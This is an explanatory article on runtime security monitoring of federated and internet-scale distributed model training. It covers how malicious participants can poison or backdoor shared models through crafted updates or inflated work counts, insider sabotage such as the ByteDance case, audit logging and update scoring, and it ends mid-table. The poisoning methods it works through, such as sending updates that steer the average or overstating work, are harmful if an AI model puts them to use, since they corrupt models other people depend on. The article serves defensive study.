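# Runtime monitoring of distributed machine learning training for security

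## How distributed training works and where an attacker can enter

Distributed training means training one machine learning model on many machines at once. A model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them step by step until the model's outputs fit the data. A company that trains in its own data centre controls every machine that computes these adjustments, but no single party has that control when hospitals, phone owners or strangers on the internet do part of the computing. Any of them may send back wrong results, by accident or on purpose, and whoever runs the training knows little about what happened on their machines. Runtime monitoring for security means watching training as it happens, so that someone can find corrupted results and respond before the model is finished.

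The best-known arrangement of this kind is federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for a method meant for phones. Photographs and typed text stay on the device, and only the result of local training leaves it. Because each phone trains for a while before it reports, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than training that synchronises continually. This also weakens security, since everyone else has fewer chances to check a participant that works alone for longer.

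### One round of federated averaging

A participant is any device, institution or machine that contributes work, and the coordinator hands out the model and combines the results. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round in five steps. First, the coordinator picks participants from those currently eligible; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen participants then download the current parameters and a training program. Each runs the program on its own data and computes an update, which is the change that local training made to the parameters. The coordinator combines the updates, a step called aggregation, often without waiting for the slowest participants. Finally, it applies the combined change to the shared model, and the next round begins.

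The notation of Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, makes this exact. Let θ stand for the shared parameters and θₖ for the parameters that participant k holds after local training. With n participants,

Δₖ = θₖ − θ

θ(new) = θ + η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

where Δₖ is the update and η sets how large a step the coordinator takes. With η = 1 the new model is simply the average of the participants' models.

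Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 1.00, and is trained with a learning rate of η = 1 by three participants whose updates are averaged. A and B train honestly and send +0.20 and +0.10. If C also trained honestly and sent +0.15, the average would be +0.15 and the parameter would move to 1.15. To move the parameter to 0.70 instead, C sends −1.20, which makes the average (0.20 + 0.10 − 1.20) / 3 = −0.30. Plain averaging doesn't limit how far one participant can move the average, so any one of n participants can make it equal T by sending n·T minus the sum of the other updates. The attacker has to know or guess that sum, but a poor guess only makes the result less precise.

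Some systems weight each machine's contribution to the average by the amount of work behind it, so if machines report their own work, an attacker can gain influence by overstating it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a language model that the research lab Pluralis trained over the internet with outside contributors. Each machine's weight in the average is the number of samples it has processed, and the machine keeps that count itself. Suppose A and B each report 100 examples while C falsely reports 800. C's share of the average rises to 80 per cent, and an update of about −0.41 now has the same effect as −1.20 did before. C would therefore stand out much less to anyone checking only the size of the updates.

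### Phones, institutions and strangers

How much damage C can do also depends on how many others take part and how often C comes back. Avent and colleagues separate training across devices from training across institutions such as hospitals or banks. Open runs over the internet fit neither description well. Besides Pluralis-8B, the main recent example is Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it with whoever registered on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly).

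| Setting | Participants in total | Active in one round | Does the same participant return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and other devices | Thousands to billions | 50 to 5,000 | Rarely |
| Institutions | 2 to about 100 | All | Every round |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 over the run | 16.9 used on average, at most 20 | Yes, under a registered identity |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 outside machines over the run | About 60 outside machines at a time | Yes, with constant joining and leaving |

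Avent and colleagues observe that a single corrupted phone may be insignificant, while a single corrupted institution could have an enormous effect. An attacker who controls a phone probably gets to take part in only one round, whereas one who controls an institution takes part in every round and can adjust the attack as the model responds. But institutions are easier to monitor, because a monitor can compare a hospital's next update with its earlier ones. Most phones in a round are new, and the coordinator may have no lasting identifier for them. A phone dropping out is also weak evidence of an attack, because Avent and colleagues expect 5 per cent or more of the phones in a round to drop out for ordinary reasons.

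Open runs, like those between institutions, have few participants, but they lack contracts and known identities. A round of Covenant-72B combined about 17 contributions, so each made up roughly 6 per cent of the average. Participants' records are tied to their registrations, and Lidin and colleagues note that a Bittensor registration can change owners, so a previous owner may have earned a participant's good record.

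### Whole copies and slices of a model

Federated averaging assumes that every participant can hold the entire model. This is called data parallelism. Each machine, or each participant's cluster, has a full copy of the model and trains on a different portion of the data. Covenant-72B used data parallelism between participants, each of whom needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. Data parallelism suits monitoring because all updates refer to the same parameters, so a monitor can compare their size and direction and test how each one changes the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. However, a monitor does not always receive full updates. To save bandwidth, participants in Covenant-72B sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in an update, coarsely rounded, and carried the remainder over to later rounds.

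Pipeline parallelism is for models too large for one participant. It divides the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and gives each machine one stage. Pluralis-8B had seven stages for its 32 transformer blocks, the repeated units of a language model. A machine receives the previous stage's outputs, called activations, runs its own layers on them and passes the results on. The last stage computes the loss, and correction signals, called gradients, then travel back through the stages. Each machine uses them to update its own parameters and does not send those updates to the other stages.

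So a monitor between two stages can measure activations and the gradients that come back, both of which vary with every batch of text, but it has no update to inspect. Pluralis-8B combined the two forms of parallelism, with several machines holding copies of the same stage and averaging their parameters. But they averaged a different 5 per cent of the parameters every 20 steps, so any given parameter could be compared only once every 400 steps, or about every five and a half hours at the run's pace of about 50 seconds a step.

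It is also harder to tell which machine caused an error in a pipeline. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), also from Pluralis, points out that an error from an early stage can grow as it passes through later layers and trigger an alarm only several stages on, so that an honest machine is blamed. The paper proposes placing trusted checking nodes between the stages. Pluralis-8B had an obvious place for them, since all activations passed through coordinating processes called trainers. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, the Pluralis-13B run of September 2026 replaced these centralised trainers with direct routing between participants' machines, so the checks would have to go elsewhere.

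### Who may be dishonest

The simplest kind of attacker, perhaps a competitor or a vandal, wants to make the model worse. It can supply false training data or send an update that no honest training produced. Khan and colleagues consider the second method much stronger because the attacker can write any numbers it likes into the update, as C did in the example above. If the attack succeeds, accuracy falls on all kinds of input and people notice, but they can't tell from the drop alone which participant caused it.

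A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs, and an attacker who plants one wants the model to seem normal otherwise. Avent and colleagues describe an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds but handles everything else correctly. Average accuracy hardly changes, so measuring it does little to reveal a backdoor, although it can expose an attacker who is trying to degrade the model. Both kinds of attacker may also control several participants and divide the work among them, within one round or across many.

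A free-rider wants payment, or a share in the result, without doing the computation. This may harm the model slightly or seriously, but the harm is a side effect. In one attack that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested, a machine skips its assigned computation and returns the same numbers every time; in another, it sends back old values. Covenant-72B rewarded participants for their contributions, which makes copying someone else's update attractive, and its scoring system included a test meant to discourage copying.

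An insider with access to the machines that run the training doesn't need to pose as a participant. The insider might be an engineer at the coordinating organisation or someone who has stolen that engineer's password, and can change the code, the stored parameters or the logs directly. In Pluralis-8B, only Pluralis's own machines computed the averages, which kept unreliable contributors from disrupting that step. Pluralis also hosted the monitoring services, so an intruder with access to both could alter the model and the evidence of tampering.

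The coordinator itself may be dishonest. Avent and colleagues note that whoever controls it can easily degrade the model or plant a backdoor. A dishonest coordinator may also try to extract participants' private data from their updates. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this by showing the coordinator only the sum of the updates. A monitor that the coordinator operates does not protect the model from the coordinator's own tampering, so participants would need evidence they can check themselves.

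### What counts as monitoring

Runtime monitoring is narrower than defence in general. It means recording what the parties do during the run, comparing the record with what honest work would look like, and reporting any discrepancy to a person or program that can act on it. The report includes the participant and the round where these are known. Three other safeguards overlap with monitoring in practice but serve different purposes.

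Robust aggregation changes the combining rule so that outlying updates lose their influence. With the median in place of the average, the updates +0.20, +0.10 and −1.20 combine to +0.10, and the parameter moves to a harmless 1.10. This works without identifying C as malicious, so the attack can go undetected and C can try again in every round.

Testing the finished model on held-out examples can show that the model is bad, but only after the computing time has been used, and it does not identify the source of the problem. It also misses a backdoor unless the test examples happen to include the inputs that trigger it.

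Verification checks whether a participant carried out the computation it was given, either by repeating the work or by relying on cryptographic proofs or protected hardware. A hospital that trains on mislabelled scans still passes if it runs the assigned program correctly, because verification covers the computation and not the data. Monitoring might still detect that the hospital's updates pull the model in an odd direction, but it might also raise a false alarm about a hospital with unusual patients, which verification would not do.

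Clipping an update means shrinking it to a fixed maximum size if it exceeds that size. With a limit of 0.50, C's −1.20 becomes −0.50, the average becomes about −0.07, and the parameter ends at 0.93. That is far better than the 0.70 reached without clipping, but the parameter has still moved in the wrong direction. If the coordinator keeps only the result, clipping is a defence but not monitoring, because nobody can find out afterwards that C sent an update more than twice the permitted size, or that it does so every round. Clipping becomes part of monitoring if the coordinator also logs C's identity, the round and the original size, and a person or program reviews the log.

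Covenant-72B rescaled contributions relative to their median size so that no single one could dominate. The rescaling itself recorded nothing, so it was not monitoring by the definition above, but a separate scoring system kept track of the participants. In Pluralis-8B, each machine clipped its own gradients to keep training stable and reported their values from before the clipping. Automatic rules could then alert the operators to exploding gradients. This is monitoring, but its weakness is that the suspected machine reports its own values.

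### The open runs of 2026

Training among strangers was for years mostly a research exercise, and it remains small next to the industry's own runs. Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* that the largest internet-trained models it considered used about a thousandth of the compute of centralised ones. Those models did not include Covenant-72B, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). That is about fifteen times the figure that Avraham and colleagues measured for Pluralis-8B.

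The run produced a usable model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's older Llama 2 70B, but trailed that model on some other tests. *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from Covenant AI, the group behind the run, describes the group's training platform as permissionless, meaning that participants can join without anyone's approval. On average, 24.4 participants were active in a round, and the system used the work of only 16.9 of them.

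The Pluralis-8B training run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Its 330 outside machines belonged to 176 operators, many of whom the organisers did not know. On 20 May alone, outside machines joined 107 times. An undated page of the system's documentation, Pluralis Research's *Agora*, lists defence against disruptive participants as future work, "not yet implemented".

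The report that Avraham and colleagues published in July describes the run's admission service, which could check a machine's hardware, its owner's account and whether its software was an unmodified copy. Pluralis also kept the first and last stages of the model to itself. But it did not own or control the hardware of the machines it admitted, and Avraham and colleagues write that they had no privileged channel for confirming that a machine was doing its work. They relied on the measurements that machines reported about themselves and on the shared directory through which the machines found one another. From these they could confirm that a machine was authorised and was serving its assigned stage, and they accepted reports of training progress only with a valid signature.

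Those checks are better at catching an impostor than an admitted machine that returns false results. The team's fault tests had a similar limit. In experiments on a smaller model, the team made machines hang or disconnect during averaging, and found that learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected contributors completed a round. The other machines can detect a missing response, but that does not help them catch a machine that promptly returns invented numbers.

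## What to record about tasks, participants and rounds

If someone finds a backdoor in a model three months after training ended, investigators will depend on what the monitor recorded during the run. They will want to know which saved version of the model first had the backdoor, whose updates went into that version, and what software those participants were running. The final parameters don't contain this information. If the coordinator kept no list of the updates it combined in each round, the investigators may never find out.

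Operators build this record from telemetry, the events and measurements that a running system reports about itself. Distributed training produces a lot of telemetry, much of it from machines that might be at fault. Operators therefore have to decide beforehand which facts to keep, and they should record the source of each one.

### Six layers of a record

| Layer | What to record | Question after an incident |
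|---|---|---|
| Task | Who submitted it, code version, configuration, approvals | Did the run use the code that someone approved? |
| Participant | Identity, certificate, software version | Who sent this work, and what software produced it? |
| Round | Who was selected, who completed, who dropped out, timings | Who could have influenced the model at this point? |
| Update | Hash, size, scores, whether the coordinator used it | What did this participant send, and did it reach the model? |
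| Model version | Hash, preceding version, list of updates combined | When did the problem enter, and which version is safe? |
| Privacy settings | Secure aggregation on or off, added noise | Which of the other facts could the monitor see at all? |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

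The record of a task needs the exact version of the training program and of the libraries it loads, because the code behind a label such as "latest version" changes. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google's server for training on Android phones accepted a task only if it came from auditable, peer-reviewed code, passed its tests in simulation and stayed within a safe range of resource use. An engineer who submitted a malicious training program this way would have needed a reviewer's approval and left a record of the code version. These checks do not protect against an insider who edits the installed files on a machine directly.

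Institutions usually identify themselves with certificates, digital documents that an authority signs and can later revoke. If the record includes each certificate's serial number, investigators can list every update that arrived under a stolen one. For blockchain registrations like those in Covenant-72B, the record also needs the date of any change of owner, or investigators may blame the new owner for the previous owner's updates.

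Google wanted phones to take part in training anonymously, so its server could not identify them by their users. It relied instead on Android's remote attestation, which gives evidence that a device and its app are genuine without identifying the user. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that someone who owns many genuine phones could still use them to manipulate the model.

The record of a round should list the participants who dropped out as well as those who finished, because absences change everyone else's influence. If ten honest participants out of 17 lose their connections, each remaining participant's share of a plain average rises from about 6 per cent to about 14 per cent, so an attacker among them more than doubles their influence without sending anything unusual.

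For each update, the coordinator can keep a full copy or only a hash. Full copies take far more storage, even for small models. Google's system trained a keyboard model that predicts the next word, with about 1.4 million parameters, in 3,000 rounds. Assuming 300 phones per round and four bytes per parameter, copies of all the updates would fill about 5 terabytes, while 32-byte hashes would need 29 megabytes. But an investigator can't recover an update from its hash, and can only use the hash to confirm that a copy from somewhere else, such as the participant's own disk, matches what the coordinator received. A reasonable compromise is to keep full copies for recent rounds and hashes for the whole run.

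Full copies let the coordinator repeat a round without a suspected participant. In the earlier example, the parameter fell from 1.00 to 0.93 even with C's update clipped. If the coordinator kept the preceding model and the other two updates, it can leave C out and compute (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15, which brings the parameter to 1.15. This repairs only that round. Participants computed every later update from the tainted model, so the operators would have to return to the last good version and retrain from there.

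Li, Chunduru and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL*, propose saving the model after every round. Each saved version would carry a provenance record that lists the participants and describes how the coordinator combined their work. New versions would be added without overwriting old ones. The paper leaves some practical questions open, including whether to store whole models, only the changes between them, or compressed updates.

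The record should include privacy settings because they explain why some values are missing. With secure aggregation, for example, the coordinator cannot log the size of C's update. An investigator who finds that field empty needs to know whether the protocol hid the value or somebody deleted it. Some systems also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person from the result. The record should state how much noise the system added, since noise can obscure a small attack.

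### What existing tools log

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, publishes guidance for running federated learning that comes close to covering all six layers. It asks operators to have monitoring in place before they use real data, and it sorts the signals into six types:

- **Service health:** whether the coordinator and participants respond, and how much processor, memory and storage they use.
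- **Training progress:** when rounds start and end, who was selected, who completed, and the dropout rate.
- **Security controls:** failed logins, expiring certificates and the version of the installed software.
- **Privacy controls:** whether enough participants are present for secure aggregation, and how much of the differential privacy allowance the run has spent.
- **Audit delivery:** how late logs arrive, whether any are missing, and whether they pass integrity checks.
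- **Cost and energy:** running time, type of hardware and storage.

It is easy to forget to record whether audit logs arrive. An operator who watches only for bad events won't notice when a machine stops sending logs, and an intruder has good reason to switch logging off. Records of computing time can also help, since a job that takes twice as long as usual may be doing something besides the assigned work.

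The guidance also tells operators to back up participant lists, privacy settings, training manifests and hashes of data manifests. A data manifest describes the files in a dataset. A hospital that shares only the manifest's hash can keep the manifest private and later show that it has not changed. The hash does not help if the scans were mislabelled from the start. The backup list omits individual updates, so an operator who followed it exactly could show that C took part but not what C sent.

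How often a tool takes measurements also limits what it can reveal. *FedMon* (Symeonides, Trihinas and Nikolaidis, 2024) presents a monitoring toolkit that by default samples processor use, memory and network traffic every 5 seconds. The toolkit records accuracy, loss and training time once per round, and the size of each participant's dataset once per experiment. At 5-second intervals, a ten-minute round gives 120 readings of processor use. These could expose a free-rider whose processor is idle when it should be training, although a dishonest participant can falsify readings from its own machine.

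Recording dataset size only once is harder to justify for security in systems that weight contributions by self-reported work, as Pluralis-8B did. A monitor that logged only a participant's first figure would miss a later, inflated one. The coordinator should log any reported number that affects the average each time it uses that number.

NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source framework for federated learning, separates two kinds of measurement that an investigator would want together. According to NVIDIA's *Monitoring*, its monitoring system covers the start and end of jobs, resource use and network statistics, but not training metrics. Training metrics reach the server by a different route, and the supported tools there keep each site's log as a separate run, as NVIDIA explains in its guide to experiment tracking. Suppose a hospital's loss jumps in round 41, and the system log shows that its training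 program restarted at 12:03. To connect the two events, the investigator needs the same job and site names in both logs and clocks that agree, which are simple to arrange in advance but hard to add later.

HiveWatch, a toolkit from the team behind the APPFL framework at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, collects more of this information in one place. According to APPFL's *HiveWatch*, the toolkit logs round starts, participants' updates, round summaries, failures and checkpoints, and can save a run for later replay. The entry for one update in APPFL's *Quick Start* has ten fields: the participant's name, the round, local accuracy and loss, the number of samples and training steps, the bytes sent, and the latitude, longitude and country.

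The example entry is enough to follow a run's progress, but it doesn't include a hash of the update or a software version. HiveWatch accepts additional fields, so an operator could add both. The logging can run on the coordinator's side, so participants don't have to install anything. The coordinator can count the bytes it receives, but it cannot directly check how many training steps a hospital performed.

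### Runs that cross organisations

Better tools at each site still leave a gap when several organisations train a model together. Li and colleagues at Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Massachusetts Amherst described this gap in September 2026 for training across the US Department of Energy's computing centres. Each centre monitors only the jobs on its own machines, and the federated learning framework logs only its own events. As a result, they write, no single party can reconstruct the state of the whole run, including which round each site had reached, how out of date its copy of the model was, how long messages took, and who caused a failure.

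If a laboratory's update arrives 40 minutes late, the coordinator's log shows only that nothing arrived in that time. The laboratory's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to processors, might show that the job waited 38 minutes for a free machine. But the laboratory might also have trained on time and held its update back to see or copy someone else's. The coordinator cannot tell from its own log which happened, and the laboratory's staff may not know that anyone considers the delay suspicious.

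Li and colleagues call for a standard telemetry format covering round events, participation, the origin of updates and communication timings. Operators would combine it with each centre's own monitoring so that everyone involved had the same view. Their evidence is their experience of building and running HiveWatch, not a controlled comparison. Still, the lack of a shared view follows directly from who has access to which logs, and it would exist with any framework.

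Agreeing on a common format would be easier than getting the centres to share records of their internal operations. The format would help most with faults and delays, where all parties want to find the cause. A dishonest site could still enter false information in the correct format. In that case, the records would mainly provide more statements to compare, which makes a consistent lie harder to maintain.

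### Rounds as sequences of events

Google's 2019 design recorded what happened on phones that the company neither owned nor could inspect. Each phone logged an event whenever it entered a new state, and the system showed these events as a short string with one character per state. The string `-v[]+*` meant that a phone had checked in, downloaded its instructions, started training, finished training, started its upload and then hit an error, which pointed to a network problem. In `-v[*`, the error came right after training began, which pointed to a problem with the model. Operators could count how often each string occurred across all phones and look for unusual numbers.

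Bonawitz and colleagues published the counts for one group of phones, about 1.5 million training sessions in all:

| String | What happened | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| `-v[]+^` | The phone trained and uploaded its result | 75% |
| `-v[]+#` | The phone trained, but the server rejected the upload | 22% |
| `-v[!` | Something interrupted the training, such as the owner picking up the phone | 2% |

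The server typically chose 130 phones for every 100 it needed, to allow for slow ones, and rejected the 22 per cent that reported after the round closed. At most 100 in 130, or 77 per cent, could succeed, which is close to the 75 per cent observed. The rejection rate would look alarming without these details, so an operator needs to know them before treating such a number as a sign of attack.

Google's engineers repeatedly used these logs and other device statistics to find faults. In one incident phones were training when they should not have been, and in another far more phones were dropping out than expected. Both were malfunctions. The strings would be less useful against a deliberate attacker, because a phone that uploads invented numbers also produces `-v[]+^`. An implausibly short training time, such as one second, might reveal the fake, but only if the system stores timings along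 with the order of events.

The server wrote nothing about a round to permanent storage until it had combined the updates. This was partly for security, so that an intruder in the data centre could not steal a log of individual updates. It also meant that investigators could not go back and examine one phone's update. Secure aggregation, discussed later, creates the same conflict between security and investigation. These details describe the system in 2019, when it served about 10 million active devices a day, and Google's current logging may be quite different.

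Engineers at Meta used a similar approach for phones, which *Applied Federated Learning* (Stojkovic, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2022) calls funnel logging. They divided the process into phases and added a check that the successes and failures in each phase add up to the successes in the phase before. If 1,000 phones download the model and the next phase shows 940 successes and 45 failures, 15 phones are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, or their logs may have gone missing. Operators can spot the gap without identifying the phones.

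Each session had a random temporary label that nobody could trace to a user, and Stojkovic and colleagues reported that without user identifiers they had difficulty ensuring the integrity of the logs. Someone who sends fake events can make a false count balance. The team was working on a way for phones to prove that they were legitimate without revealing whose they were. Logging more about each phone would make fraud easier to detect, but the team warned that a developer trying to fix a bug could accidentally log users' information.

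### Logs that reveal tampering

Operators may not be able to stop an intruder from altering the log, but they can make the change visible with a keyed hash, also called an HMAC. It is a fingerprint like an ordinary hash, except that computing it requires a secret key. In a chained log, each entry carries a keyed hash, or tag, that also covers the tag of the entry before it:

tagᵢ = HMAC(K, entryᵢ ‖ tagᵢ₋₁)

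where K is the secret key and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of text. The procedure has four steps:

1. The logging program writes an entry, for example "round 41, C's update received, size 1.20".
2. It joins the previous entry's tag to this text and computes the keyed hash of both. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous tag.
3. It stores the result next to the entry as the new tag.
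4. Later, a separate program that has the key recomputes every tag from the beginning and compares it with the stored one.

If an intruder changes C's size from 1.20 to 0.40, the recomputed tag for that entry no longer matches the stored one, and the intruder can't produce a matching tag without the key. Deleting the entry or swapping two entries also fails, because each tag depends on the one before it.

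An intruder can cut entries off the end of the log, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. To catch this, the logging program has to send the latest tag and the number of entries to another machine at regular intervals. An intruder who copies the key from the logging machine can also rewrite the log from any point and give every entry a valid tag. Tags that had already reached another machine would expose changes to older entries, but the intruder could still forge everything logged since the last tag was sent.

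Anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one, since both require the same key. This is acceptable when a company checks its own logs, but less suitable for hospitals that do not fully trust the coordinator, because a coordinator with the key could rewrite the history of the run. Digital signatures work better for these hospitals because the coordinator signs each entry with a private key, and the hospitals check it with a public key that cannot create signatures. If the hospitals also keep copies of the latest tag, the coordinator can't replace the log without their noticing.

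Even a perfect chain does not show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. A hospital's software could log "trained for 200 steps on 500 scans" without opening a single scan, and the chain would still protect the false entry. *Federated Learning with sensitive data* (Levula, 2025) addresses this with a prototype for a platform under development at Turku University of Applied Sciences in Finland. The training application writes its claimed actions to a chained log, a separate monitoring library observes file system activity, and the prototype compares the two. If the application claims to have saved a new model at 12:06 but no file changed at that time, something is wrong with either the application or the log.

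This is a stronger check than a log alone, and it should work well against a faulty application or an intruder who has taken over only the training program. It is weaker against the hospital itself, because whoever administers the machine can tamper with the file monitor or have a script open and save the expected files without training anything. File activity also doesn't show whether the calculations in between were correct.

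### A specimen record

Each value in a record should come with a note of who supplied it, because the value is only as reliable as its source. The sample record below covers C's part in one round of the earlier example, with invented details and shortened hashes.

| Field | Value | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Scan classifier 7, submitted by engineer 12 | Coordinator |
| Code version | 5e1c…a90b, approved by engineers 4 and 9 | Code review system |
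| Configuration | b36f…04d1 | Coordinator |
| Participant | Hospital C, certificate 3F21, not revoked | Coordinator, after checking the certificate |
| Software version | 77d0…3be2 | Hospital C |
| Round | 41; 3 selected, 3 completed, 0 dropped out | Coordinator |
| Starting model | Version 40, hash 18ac…f733 | Coordinator |
| Model delivered | 12:00:09 | Coordinator |
| Training time | 6 minutes 20 seconds | Hospital C |
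| Update received | 12:06:41 | Coordinator |
| Work done | 500 scans, 200 steps | Hospital C |
| Loss on local data | 0.42 before training, 0.31 after | Hospital C |
| Update hash | c4b8…19fe | Coordinator |
| Update size | 1.20, clipped to 0.50 | Coordinator |
| Direction | Opposite to A's and B's | Coordinator |
| Decision | Used after clipping, weight one third | Coordinator |
| Resulting model | Version 41, hash e07a…52cd | Coordinator |
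| Privacy settings | Secure aggregation off, no added noise | Coordinator |
| Previous tag | 90e2…6b15 | Logging program |
| This entry's tag | d15a…c872 | Logging program |

The training time that C reported is consistent with the 6 minutes and 32 seconds between delivery and receipt, leaving 12 seconds for the upload. But a machine that waited for six minutes and then sent invented numbers would produce the same times, so they don't prove that C did the training.

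C reports that training reduced the loss on its own scans, yet its update points the opposite way from the other two. C may have very different patients, or it may have made up the loss. One record can't establish the cause, but it provides what an investigator needs to continue: the starting model, the hash of what C sent, and the code that C should have run. If the same pattern appears in every round, the investigator can ask C for the stored update and the data behind it.

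A log this detailed needs protection. For example, HiveWatch's participant records can include a location and an IP address, according to APPFL's *Map Dashboard*. An intruder who reads such a log could learn which institutions take part, where their machines are, and which updates the coordinator accepted.

### The ByteDance case

In October 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, but that commercial projects, online services and its large models were unaffected. The case is a rare public example of the insider threat, although it happened on the company's own machines and not in federated learning. The South China Morning Post reported that social media posts had described a disrupted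 cluster of more than 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called some of the claims seriously exaggerated.

ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars. It alleged that the intern tampered with the work in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared computing resources, according to TechNode (2024). A court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

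The people involved disagree about how extensive the interference was. The former intern admits to stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. Former colleagues say the sabotage lasted about four months and affected two projects. They describe weeks of searching logs and rerunning jobs, because the failures were intermittent and could have had many causes, including hardware, data and the training code.

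The colleagues say they found the cause by accident on 30 July 2024, when a team member looking into a faulty job noticed that someone had modified data-loading code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, on one machine. The team checked the login records and found that only the machine's owner and the intern had logged in. The next day they found files in the intern's personal directory that they believed were tools for disrupting training.

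The record of who had used the machine quickly led to a suspect, but the team had no reason to consult it until someone happened to see the altered code. A routine software check could have alerted them much earlier. If a program on another machine had compared the hash of every library file with the approved version whenever a job started, it would have reported modified files at the next start. A check made only then can miss a file that someone changes during a job and restores afterwards, so a careful operator would repeat it at random times.

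The former intern admits to stopping programs, which does not require changing any library. A log of which account stopped which job would have helped, and an operating system or scheduler can keep one. Five unexplained stops from the same account in ten days would stand out to anyone who reviewed it. For the log to be reliable, the system has to send it to a machine where the team's members cannot edit it.

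The colleagues' most serious allegation, reported in Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), is that the logged values looked normal while altered code was disrupting the training. If that is right, chaining those logs would have made no difference, because the values were already false when they were logged. The team would have needed a measurement independent of the training program. For example, a separate program could load two consecutive saved models and calculate how far the parameters had moved. If the training log records a change of 0.10 and the saved models differ by 0.30, one of the two is wrong.

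A criminal case from Beijing shows how long an insider's actions can go unnoticed without disguise. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that an engineer's department moved to new servers in the summer of 2024. The company had announced that the department would lose access to the old ones, but the engineer's password still worked in September. The engineer logged in, started deleting another department's files with full administrator rights, and went home. Maintenance staff stopped the deletion 17 hours later, after it had erased 89 terabytes, including training data and models in development. Comparing the active accounts with the list of people who were supposed to have access would have revealed the open account weeks before anyone used it.

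## Scoring a participant's contribution

The record of round 41 contained roughly twenty facts about participant C. To decide how much influence C should have, the coordinator has to reduce these facts to a score, a number that estimates how useful or suspicious a participant's work is. The measurements behind a score can come from three sources, which differ in reliability and in the resources they require.

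| Who produces the measurement | Examples | How an attacker can get round it | Cost to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant reports it | Training loss, number of examples | Report a false number | Almost nothing |
| The coordinator computes it from the update | Length, direction, compressibility | Shape a harmful update so that it looks ordinary | A few passes over the update |
| The coordinator tests the update on data it holds | Change in loss | Do harm that the test data don't show | Running the model for every update tested |

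C can report a false loss without changing anything else about its attack. But the coordinator measures the length of C's update from the numbers it receives, so C can change the length only by altering the update itself, which may weaken the attack. A test is even harder to cheat on, because the update must improve the model on examples that C has not seen.

The resources required rise in the same order. A reported loss takes a few bytes, and computing an update's length takes about two operations per parameter. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for every token, so testing one update on 2,000 tokens takes roughly 2,000 times as much computation as measuring its length. With a large model and many participants, a coordinator may only have enough computing power to test some of the updates.

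*SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares updates statistically and also tests each one on a separate set of handwritten digits. It detected 75 per cent of malicious participants. The rate fell to 66.75 per cent without the statistical comparison and to 38.25 per cent without the test. The experiment was small, with 20 participants and three rounds on an easy task. The system's trust score also rises with the size of the update, on the assumption that attackers produce small gradients, so an attacker could raise its score by multiplying its update by ten.

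### Length, direction and loss

The length of an update, or its norm, measures how far the update would move the model:

‖Δₖ‖ = √(Δₖ₁² + Δₖ₂² + … + Δₖd²)

where d is the number of parameters. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths:

cos(Δⱼ, Δₖ) = (Δⱼ₁Δₖ₁ + Δⱼ₂Δₖ₂ + … + ΔⱼdΔₖd) / (‖Δⱼ‖ · ‖Δₖ‖)

It equals 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The loss score is the improvement that an update brings on the coordinator's data:

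sₖ = L(θ) − L(θ + Δₖ)

where L is the loss on those data. A positive score means that the update helps.

Suppose a model has two parameters, both currently 1, and its loss on the coordinator's data is (θ₁ − 2)² + (θ₂ − 2)². The loss starts at 1 + 1 = 2. Participants A and B train honestly, C reverses the sign of its update before sending it, and D copies B's update instead of training.

A sends (0.3, 0.4), which has length √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Its cosine with B's update is (0.12 + 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96. Adding A's update moves the parameters to (1.3, 1.4), where the loss is 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85, so A's loss score is 2 − 0.85 = 1.15.

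| Participant | Update | Length | Average cosine with the other three | Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.31 | +1.15 |
| B, honest | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.33 | +1.15 |
| C, reversed | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −0.97 | −1.65 |
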